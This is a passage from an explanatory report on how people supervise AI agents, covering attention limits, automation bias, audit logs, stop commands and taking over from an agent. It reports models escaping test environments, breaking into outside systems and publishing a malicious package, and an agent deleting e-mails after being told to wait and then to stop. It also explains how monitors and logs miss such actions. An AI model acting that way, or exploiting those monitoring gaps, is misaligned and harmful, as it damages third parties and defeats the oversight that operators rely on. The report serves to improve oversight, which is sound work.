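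People also noticed less when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 per cent of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent selected and missed the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made a choice, which took their attention away from the page.

### Attention fades during a long watch

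Psychologists began studying this kind of work during the Second World War. In 1943 the British Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its operators missed German submarines on their radar screens, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for over two hours and report rare irregular movements of the pointer. Even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for that long without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

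Researchers call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*. It typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to earlier research summarised in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still dispute its cause after more than 75 years.

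The median Claude Code turn ends long before this decline begins. A 45-minute run is long enough for nearly all of the decline to occur, and so is an hour spent watching consecutive short runs. Changing the person on watch every half hour would come too late to prevent most of the loss. However, *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* points out that the speed and size of the decline depend on the task, so Mackworth's results can't be used to set a safe shift length for supervising agents.

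Detections can decline because people become worse at telling a signal from the background or because they become more reluctant to report one (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). The same distinction matters for rare harmful actions.

### Missing what hardly ever happens

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets missed was four times as high when 1 per cent of bags contained a target as when 50 per cent did.

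Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from harmless items (*d′*) from the amount of evidence the person needs before reporting one (*c*):

*catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)*

*false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)*

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 reads 10,000 commands, one of which is destructive. If c is 0, the reviewer has an 84 per cent chance of catching it but also stops about 1,590 harmless commands. If c rises to 1, the reviewer stops only about 230 harmless commands, but the chance of catching the destructive one falls to 50 per cent. The reviewer can still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones equally well, because d′ has not changed,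 but now needs stronger evidence before stopping one.

Caruso and colleagues found a large shift of this kind when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to recognise them. The shift was not significantly smaller among radiologists and airport security officers than among novices. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which suggests the published results exaggerate the effect.

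The effect also occurs in ordinary professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during everyday work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 30 per cent from this research.

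A newer experiment suggests a different cause, mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. The T appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of the displays. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the difference in misses between the two rates.

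What a company should do depends on the cause. If reviewers demand too much evidence before interrupting an agent, the company can tell them that a needless interruption does far less harm than losing a database. If their minds wander, that reminder will not help much, and they need shorter stretches of review or a more active task. The same reviewer may have both problems.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in judgment in studies where participants learned after each decision whether they were right, presumably because a long series of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people not to expect a target. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, which may be why a shift in judgment explained less of their result. An engineer gets uneven feedback, because dozens of runs end well each week, which confirms that harm is rare, while a missed mistake may produce no message.

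The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but it also increased false alarms.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

A person checking an agent's work starts with the agent's answer as well as the work itself, whereas a baggage screener has only the bag. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes the usual two types of automation-bias error, which are omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, and commission errors, where they follow the system's wrong advice. An engineer makes a commission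 error if they approve the archive's deletion because the prompt wrongly labels it "safe to remove".

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

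| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. They normally rate mammograms without such advice, so most would probably have done better without it.

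These percentages don't carry over directly to a real product. The researchers supplied the suggestions, and after the first ten, 30 per cent were wrong. When an agent makes fewer mistakes, people have fewer reminders to doubt it, but also fewer mistakes to miss. Wrong advice given in words seems to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis.

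Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. In a flight simulation described in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Two engineers who read the same misleading description are likely to make the same mistake. Participants in the simulation did better when the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's advice.

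### What applies to infrastructure operators

None of these experiments measured how often engineers catch an agent's harmful changes to a live system. The participants wrote short functions, judged answers from the web, shopped online or looked at images, so their catch rates are poor estimates for a team that runs databases or a power grid.

The closest match in this research to checking an agent's work is the job of network defence analysts, who investigate alerts about possible attacks. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes the job as tedious and monotonous, with many alerts, most of them false positives. However, those alerts come from conventional monitoring software, and analysts don't also have to follow an agent's reasoning.

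The conditions behind the older findings are common when people supervise agents on infrastructure. Runs can be long, the agent is usually right, and serious harm is rare. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by agents of business customers and other users of its programming interface, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Harmful calls must be rarer still. If one action in 10,000 is destructive, an engineer who reviews 100 a day will see a destructive one about every 100 working days. Most experiments on rare targets used rates of 2 to 5 per cent, and few went below 1 per cent. The effect could be stronger at the much lower rates in operations, but that is an extrapolation.

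*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the rare-target effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Engineers are probably susceptible too, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. A command that deletes a database contains words an engineer knows to look for, whereas a tumour may be a faint patch in a complicated image. Engineers also know their own systems, and programming skill made a large difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

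However, the harm an infrastructure command does often depends on facts that aren't on the screen. The engineer in the disk run could not have learned what the archive was for by paying closer attention. Anthropic notes that software development is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before they release it. But a change to a live server may take effect before anyone can test it.

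This makes it important to decide beforehand which result would reveal a mistake, and to check for it while the change can still be undone. For the disk run, the engineer could take a snapshot before the agent starts, then try restoring from the archive before deleting the snapshot. If the archive was missing, the restore would fail, even if the engineer had paid no attention to the run.

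## Audit logs: what a record can prove and when anyone reads it

An engineer who overlooks a harmful action during a run may still find it afterwards in the audit log. Logging continues at night and at weekends without tiring anyone. But an entry prevents harm only if someone sees it, understands it and acts while there is still time to intervene.

### From an entry to a response

Suppose that at ten on a Monday morning, an agent testing a connection opens a database server to the whole internet and doesn't close it afterwards. At four that afternoon, an intruder finds the server and copies the customer records. Nobody can undo the copying, so the company has six hours to notice that the server is open and close it.

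The software writes the log entry within a second. Once an hour it copies new entries to a central store, where a program searches them for changes to firewall rules. At 11:05 the program finds the entry and calls the on-call engineer, who closes the server by 11:30. The log has helped to prevent a leak that would have happened four and a half hours later.

Each step could have failed. If the entry says only "ran fix_network.sh", the search finds nothing, because the firewall change is inside the script. If the program sends an e-mail instead of calling, the message may go unread, like the 97 e-mails that Knight Capital's system sent before the market opened. An engineer without permission to change the firewall must first find someone who has it. And if the company has no search program and relies on a colleague who reviews the log on Fridays, that person learns about the leak four days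 late.

A log can help people understand a problem faster and, with an alert attached, hear about it sooner. It doesn't lengthen the intervention window, so neither helps when the harm is complete within seconds, as it was at PocketOS.

### What a useful record contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) names five dimensions of what an agent system needs so that auditors can later reach a defensible verdict. A system can fail on any one of them while doing well on the rest. The right-hand column applies them to the disk run.

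| Dimension | Question for the auditor | What the disk run's log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full path of the deleted directory, not just "delete command" |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The approval prompt, the answer and any earlier attempt that the software refused |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Every fact that a rule depends on, such as whether the backup software uses the directory |
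| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | A way to tell the agent from an engineer whose account it uses |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

A log can include every action and still be of little use. If it shows that an agent queried a database but leaves out the query, the auditor can't tell what the agent asked for. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many relevant actions appear in the log and how many of the necessary fields each entry contains.

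Context can also change the meaning of an action. In one of their examples, an agent sends an e-mail after a person approves it. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, and that the agent had then changed the text and tried again. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell ordinary work from an attempt to get round the policy.

A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires a person's approval for any deletion larger than 10 GB. If the log doesn't record the size of each deletion, nobody can use it to tell which deletions needed approval.

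Keeping such records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis scans the call's arguments, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed entry with the arguments, the decision and the output. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, Aegis would add about a third of a second in total to the forty tool calls allowed in the disk run.

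These figures cover only the software's processing. When Aegis holds a call for a person to review, the agent waits as long as it would at any other approval prompt. But because Aegis acts before the call runs, it can stop the action in the same step that records it, which a log written afterwards cannot do.

Nian and colleagues' definition of an auditable system doesn't require violations to be discovered quickly. They measure the time from a violation to its detection, but only as a diagnostic figure. A company could meet their definition in full and discover every violation six months late. That is reasonable for judging accountability, since a late verdict can still be correct, but it means that people can't necessarily control an auditable agent.

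### Why a sealed log can be incomplete

Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did. A common technique is the hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and a check of the chain exposes the edit. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so another party should hold a copy of a recent one.

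This protects the log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. *Completeness* means that the software wrote an entry for every action. If the software skips an action, it links the entries before and after the gap, and every hash still matches.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this by altering the *harness* of a coding agent called aider. The harness is the software that runs a model's tool calls and usually writes the log as well. In 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness also computed a hash chain over its own log, and the chain passed the check in all 28 runs despite these errors. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, report that a separate log outside the harness flagged all 28.

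The hash chain wasn't faulty. Nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it, but what the harness wrote was already wrong.

A separate log can expose such errors because a harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, whatever it writes down. Dai and colleagues recorded these calls and actions themselves and compared their record with the harness's log. They classed events missing from the harness's log as omissions and events found only there as fabrications. On one set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. On another set, in five formats, it caught 109 of 115 altered logs.

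Logs can also have gaps without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so every change they would have made to a system was prevented, not just left out of the logs. But a reviewer who wanted to know whether the model had tried to delete something might find no record of the attempt.

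Of the 365 logs in the study that the researchers hadn't altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a log alone whether it is misleading. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software, and a model from another company reached the same conclusion.

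A second record of what an agent does on infrastructure is often easy to get. A cloud provider can log every request it receives and a database can log every change, whatever the agent's harness writes. The company still has to compare the records and make sure the agent's account can't edit or delete the second one. If the agent can reach a server by a route that neither record covers, the comparison won't show what the agent did there.

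### When a logged click isn't proof of approval

A company might say that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check such a claim until the company specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

Their rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the evidence covers every relevant action and each one followed the policy. It is *contradicted* if reliable records show even one violation. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

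Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm's agent summarises documents and e-mails them. Before the agent sends an external e-mail with an attachment, the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a *grant*, that names the recipient and identifies the exact file. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records what leaves the firm. An auditor wants to know whether every external e-mail with an attachment in March followed the policy.

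| What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Settings that include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| One e-mail for which the agent's log, the grant and the delivery all match | This e-mail followed the policy |
| One e-mail with a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | This e-mail broke the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
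| One e-mail with no grant in its log entry, and a grant log that the firm has lost for that hour | Undecidable for this e-mail |
| A signed agent log that passes its check and shows three e-mails, while the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth, which a person may have sent from the same account |

A logged click is weak evidence, as the e-mail with a confirmation but no grant shows. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which shows that someone using the account confirmed something on a screen, but not that they approved this file for this recipient. What a person sees can differ from what the software runs, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, where the vendor changed only the text of the prompt.

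A company can make an approval checkable by tying it to the exact action. In the disk run, the approval would name the server, the delete command and the full path of "archive_old". A gateway outside the agent's control would compare these details with the command before running it. If the agent tried to delete "archive" instead, the approval wouldn't match and the gateway would refuse. For a command such as "python3 setup.py", the approval would also need a hash of setup.py, because changing the file changes what the command does.

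One exact approval can cover several actions. Zhao and colleagues let a single grant list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve them all at once.

But a record can't show what the person understood. With an exact approval, the company could prove that the engineer had approved deleting this archive on this server. It would still have lost the archive, because the engineer didn't know what the files were for.

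Zhao and colleagues also prove that an agent's own log can never be enough to support a claim of this kind. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records, while independent records are accurate. For example, the agent might send two e-mails in March, both with grants, or it might also send a third without a grant and not log it. Its log would be identical in both cases, so any rule based only on that log must give the same result, and "supported" would be wrong in the second case. One well-documented violation can therefore disprove a company's claim, but to prove it the company needs evidence that rules out unrecorded violations. A legal duty to keep logs doesn't solve this problem unless it also specifies who must write them.

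### How much a sample misses

Agents can write far more entries than anyone has time to read, so a reviewer may look only at a sample. Suppose a log contains five related harmful actions and the reviewer reads a random 2 per cent of the entries. The chance of reading at least one of the five is:

*1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%*

The reviewer also has to recognise the action as harmful. If they recognise 40 per cent of the harmful entries they read, the chance of detecting at least one falls to:

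*1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.4)⁵ ≈ 3.9%*

The 40 per cent is an assumption, but it isn't especially pessimistic. Dai and colleagues had three people read each log and judge whether someone had altered it. At least two of the three noticed the change in 37 per cent of the altered logs, and wrongly suspected one in 10 per cent of the unaltered logs. Recognising a destructive command is a different task, and may be easier when the command is as plain as "volumeDelete".

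Reading five times as many entries raises the chance of detection to about 18 per cent. A reviewer who reads every entry still has only a 92 per cent chance of recognising at least one of the five, assuming their attention never fades.

Choosing which entries to read is more efficient than sampling them at random. In a log of 10,000 entries, a 2 per cent sample is 200. If 0.8 per cent of the entries record irreversible actions, the rate Anthropic estimated for tool calls, the reviewer can read all 80 of them and 120 others. If the five harmful actions are among the 80, the chance of detection rises from 3.9 to 92 per cent for the same amount of reading.

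This works only if the log has fields that identify such actions. It also misses harm that begins with a reversible step, such as opening a database server to the internet. That change is easy to reverse, so its log entry wouldn't be among the 80.

Reading whole runs instead of scattered entries gives the reviewer more context, but it can make detection less likely. If all five actions happen in the same run and the reviewer reads 2 per cent of runs, they have a 98 per cent chance of seeing none of the actions.

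A program can read every log, but someone then has to check its false alarms. In Dai and colleagues' study, the model best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the others. If 10 logs in 1,000 were altered, it would flag about 5 of them and about 50 unaltered ones, so a person would have to check about 11 logs, on average, to find one that had been altered.

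None of these percentages reflects the delay between logging and review. If a reviewer reads a sample once a week, the average entry is three and a half days old when they read it.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic had detailed records of its models breaking into other organisations' systems, but nobody found the break-ins for months. They happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

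The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the more detailed assessment that Anthropic published in September.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's systems |
| From April | Three other models entered the systems of three organisations |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
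| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing its records and stopped its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It had identified the three incidents that began in April |
| 27 July | It notified the three organisations |
| August | It found the January incident |
| 9 September | It published the January incident and its assessment |

Anthropic took a day to find three incidents in the records of 141,006 test runs, but the records of the earliest had existed for about three months before it looked. The January incident took about seven months to come to light, because the first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything themselves.

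Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the delay. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size, but a 2 per cent sample would have had a 13 per cent chance of including at least one of the seven runs involved in the four incidents.

People would often have had time to intervene. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the case Anthropic later judged most serious, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881. By about action 70 it had decided to publish a malicious software package, but it didn't succeed until about action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, people would have had about seven hours between the decision and the publication to stop it, even in a ten-hour run.

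An alert at the moment of publication would have come much later in the chain of events. PyPI, the public registry where the model had published the package, removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 moved faster. In one run it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and about 25 actions later it began downloading users' e-mail addresses. If its actions were evenly spaced, that took between 7 and 25 minutes, which is enough time to intervene only if someone is already on call and knows how to stop the run. It later deleted a user account.

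The January run contained an even clearer sign. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model started looking elsewhere only after that, and it entered a third party's machine. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. An alert on the first failed attempt could have brought in a person before the model reached anyone else's system.

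Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, so the company no longer has to wait for someone to read the log before stopping the harm.

### What the records made possible

Without the records, Anthropic might never have known about the break-ins, although it was too late to prevent them. It could use the records to tell the affected organisations what had happened, start working with them on repairs, and look for similar cases. In August it searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

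Anthropic also used the records to correct its first explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. In one test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent during the run itself.

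Anthropic could also replay the run from chosen points and change one detail at a time. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. This matters to companies that rely on a warning in the original instructions, because an agent may take hundreds of steps after reading it.

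A monitoring program tested on the same record flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the program flagged about half.

An agent's reasoning helps a reviewer understand a mistake, but it is the agent's own account, so the reviewer should check it against what the agent did. AI models used as reviewers are poor at distinguishing the two. In Dai and colleagues' study, they overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words.

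A log is far better for diagnosis than the finished work alone. Given the log, the three models in that study correctly named the fault an agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, but none did so in more than 17 per cent when given only the final code. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can give a correct and harmless answer after using resources it had no permission to use, which someone who checks only the answer will miss.

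A log can also limit later harm when the original damage is permanent. In the disk run, a colleague who reads the log the next morning knows that the company needs a new full backup. How much a log helps with repairs depends on what it contains. If an agent overwrites 400 prices, someone can restore them from a log that includes the old prices, but a log of only the command shows little more than where the damage is.

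Someone outside the company has to see the record for it to provide accountability. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Companies don't always volunteer such information. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and that OpenAI didn't disclose this until Reuters made it public.

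## Stopping an agent, taking over and undoing damage

An alert or log entry is only useful if the person who receives it can act on it. They may have to stop the agent, take over its task and undo the damage, and each job needs its own preparation. An engineer might stop an agent within seconds but not know how to finish the database migration it was halfway through.

### The agent that kept deleting e-mail

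In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and can control it from a chat app. It started deleting messages without asking.

Yue had used the same instructions on a small test inbox for weeks. She said afterwards that her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's text limit, and that her instruction was lost as a result. The instruction was only text for the model to follow. With an approval prompt, separate software would have held each deletion until she approved it, even after the model lost the instruction.

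In a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. Yue then ran to the computer and killed every process on it. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of e-mails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

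PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the software aborts a run when someone sends a phrase from a specific list as a separate message. By default, it passes any other message to the model as guidance for its next step. All three of Yue's commands are on the list today, but OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" only in a test version released just after the incident, so the software had probably treated her commands as ordinary messages.

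The story comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. The change to the list makes the account more believable.

OpenClaw deleted the e-mails with shell commands, as an agent on a server would, although losing old e-mails is much less serious than losing a production database. Yue noticed the problem early and understood it in about a minute. Most of the delay came when she tried to stop the agent, because the stop command she could reach from her phone didn't work as she expected.

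### What a stop command has to reach

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started.

| Part of the agent's work | What can happen if the stop command misses it |
|---|---|
| The model's loop | The agent keeps choosing and making tool calls |
| Running processes | A script the agent launched keeps deleting files |
| Subagents | They carry on with their share of the task |
| Queued jobs | Work begins after everyone believes the agent has stopped |
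| Credentials | Any process that still holds them can change the system |

According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, sending "/stop" in the chat ends the session's current work, clears its queue and cancels its active subagents. If some subagents keep running, the software reports how many it stopped and how many it didn't. A similar command for programs leaves the subagents running unless the command names a specific run. Subagents also keep running when the agent that started them times out.

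Stopping background processes requires a separate command, which OpenClaw tells people to ask the agent to run. That works if the agent is just busy with the wrong task, but it is a poor arrangement if the agent is ignoring the user.

Killing every process, as Yue did, doesn't guarantee that the agent stays stopped either. When OpenClaw's current software restarts, it automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents, even after a forced shutdown. This is useful after a power cut, but after a harmful run an engineer has to make sure the subagents don't resume.

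Claude Code has similar distinctions. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the Esc key stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. To kill background subagents, the user has to press a different key combination twice within three seconds. In the screen that lists background sessions, Esc only closes the list, and Anthropic notes that the sessions keep running. Anthropic's release notes also record a bug, since fixed, in which a background session stalled, restarted and repeated work that the user had cancelled with Esc.

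Engineers need to know these differences before an emergency. A harmless trial run with one subagent, one background process and one queued job would show which of them keep running after a stop command.

### Taking away the agent's access

A stop command relies on the agent's own software to carry it out. If the company revokes the agent's credentials instead, the cloud provider or database refuses the agent's calls, even if the company doesn't know which computer the agent is running on or whether a forgotten subagent is still active.

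AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to cut off access granted through a *role*, a set of permissions that people and programs can take on for a limited time. An administrator clicks a button, and AWS adds a rule that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before that moment. The rule also covers anyone who takes on the role in the next 30 seconds or so, because the change takes time to spread through AWS's systems. If the rule takes the full 30 seconds to reach the service the agent is using, an agent that acts every 20 seconds can make one or two more changes.

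Anyone who takes on the role after those 30 seconds gets working credentials, so an agent that can log in without a person's help can regain access. An agent that has found a long-term key in a file can also keep using it, because the rule doesn't affect those keys.

Revoking a shared role can delay repairs, because everyone using the role loses access at once, including any engineers working on those repairs, and has to log in again. AWS recommends blocking one identity instead of disabling the whole role. This is possible only if the company can tell the agent's sessions from everyone else's, which is a reason to give each agent its own identity. Someone on call also needs permission to revoke access, or the team will have to reach an administrator first.

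Revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel requests the provider has already accepted, and it also prevents the agent from cleaning up. If an agent is deleting customer records, an engineer should cut off its access immediately, but if it is halfway through a password change and doing no other harm, it may be better to let it finish.

### Why taking over is hard

Once the agent has stopped, a person may have to complete its task by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains why automation makes this difficult. Designers automate most of a job and leave operators with the parts that can't be automated, along with the tiring work of monitoring the machine. The operators no longer practise the job every day, but they still have to do it when the machine fails. Bainbridge therefore argued that automation increases the training operators need.

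Suppose five engineers restore a database from backup 20 times a year, or four times each. If an agent takes over 19 of those restores, each engineer will do one every five years on average, and it will probably be difficult, because the agent couldn't do it.

Besides lacking practice, people who have been monitoring an automated system lose track of what it is doing and why, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop problem*. An engineer who takes over from an agent halfway through moving a database has to work out, while customers wait, which tables are finished and which one caused trouble. An engineer who had been moving the tables by hand would already know.

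Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in self-driving cars that ask the driver to take control when they reach a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally take longer if they have been doing something else, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*.

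People do not regain control as soon as they respond to a takeover request. In the experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the vehicle, and 21.20 seconds in the slowest case. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 195 metres in the average total of seven seconds.

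A warning can also come too late for almost any driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars at the limits of their automation. The cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before drifting out of their lane. The average driver in the 520 cases needed about five times as long.

These times don't apply to servers, because a driver can see the road and usually has years of practice, whereas an engineer may spend half an hour finding out what state a system is in. But engineers, like drivers, are likely to regain control some time after they respond. A company that records only how quickly its engineers answer an alert doesn't measure that delay.

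### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent well requires expertise, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of the task. People maintain these by gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems, which is the work they hand to the agent. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never develop the skills needed to check the agent's work.

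They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer tends to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, the model may become better at producing confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, because it is easier to measure whether someone approved a plan than whether they reviewed it carefully.

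Much of their evidence on declining skill comes from other uses of automation, such as AI-assisted colonoscopy, essay writing with a chatbot, drone supervision and decision aids. The evidence on agents consists mainly of two 2026 studies of software developers and accounts from some developers who found the work mind-numbing. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also grew distant from the code they had to review and found even simple problems hard to fix. In the other study, whose title quotes the remark "I'm not reading all of that", Catalan and colleagues looked at how much thought engineers put into working with coding agents.

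These findings support the claim that people engage less closely with work they have given to an agent. They don't establish that these people have become less skilled, which would require testing them without the agent before and after months of use. Loss of skill is still plausible, because people in many occupations get worse at things they stop doing.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's user is expected to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

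Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and retraining for experts. The five engineers in the earlier example could each restore a copy of the database by hand once a quarter. Each would again do four restores a year, and the company would learn whether its backups work.

### Google's cooling system

An early attempt to give AI direct control of physical infrastructure kept a way to return to ordinary operation. In 2016, Google and the AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended how to run the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation (MIT Technology Review, 2018). In August 2018, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system now made the changes itself.

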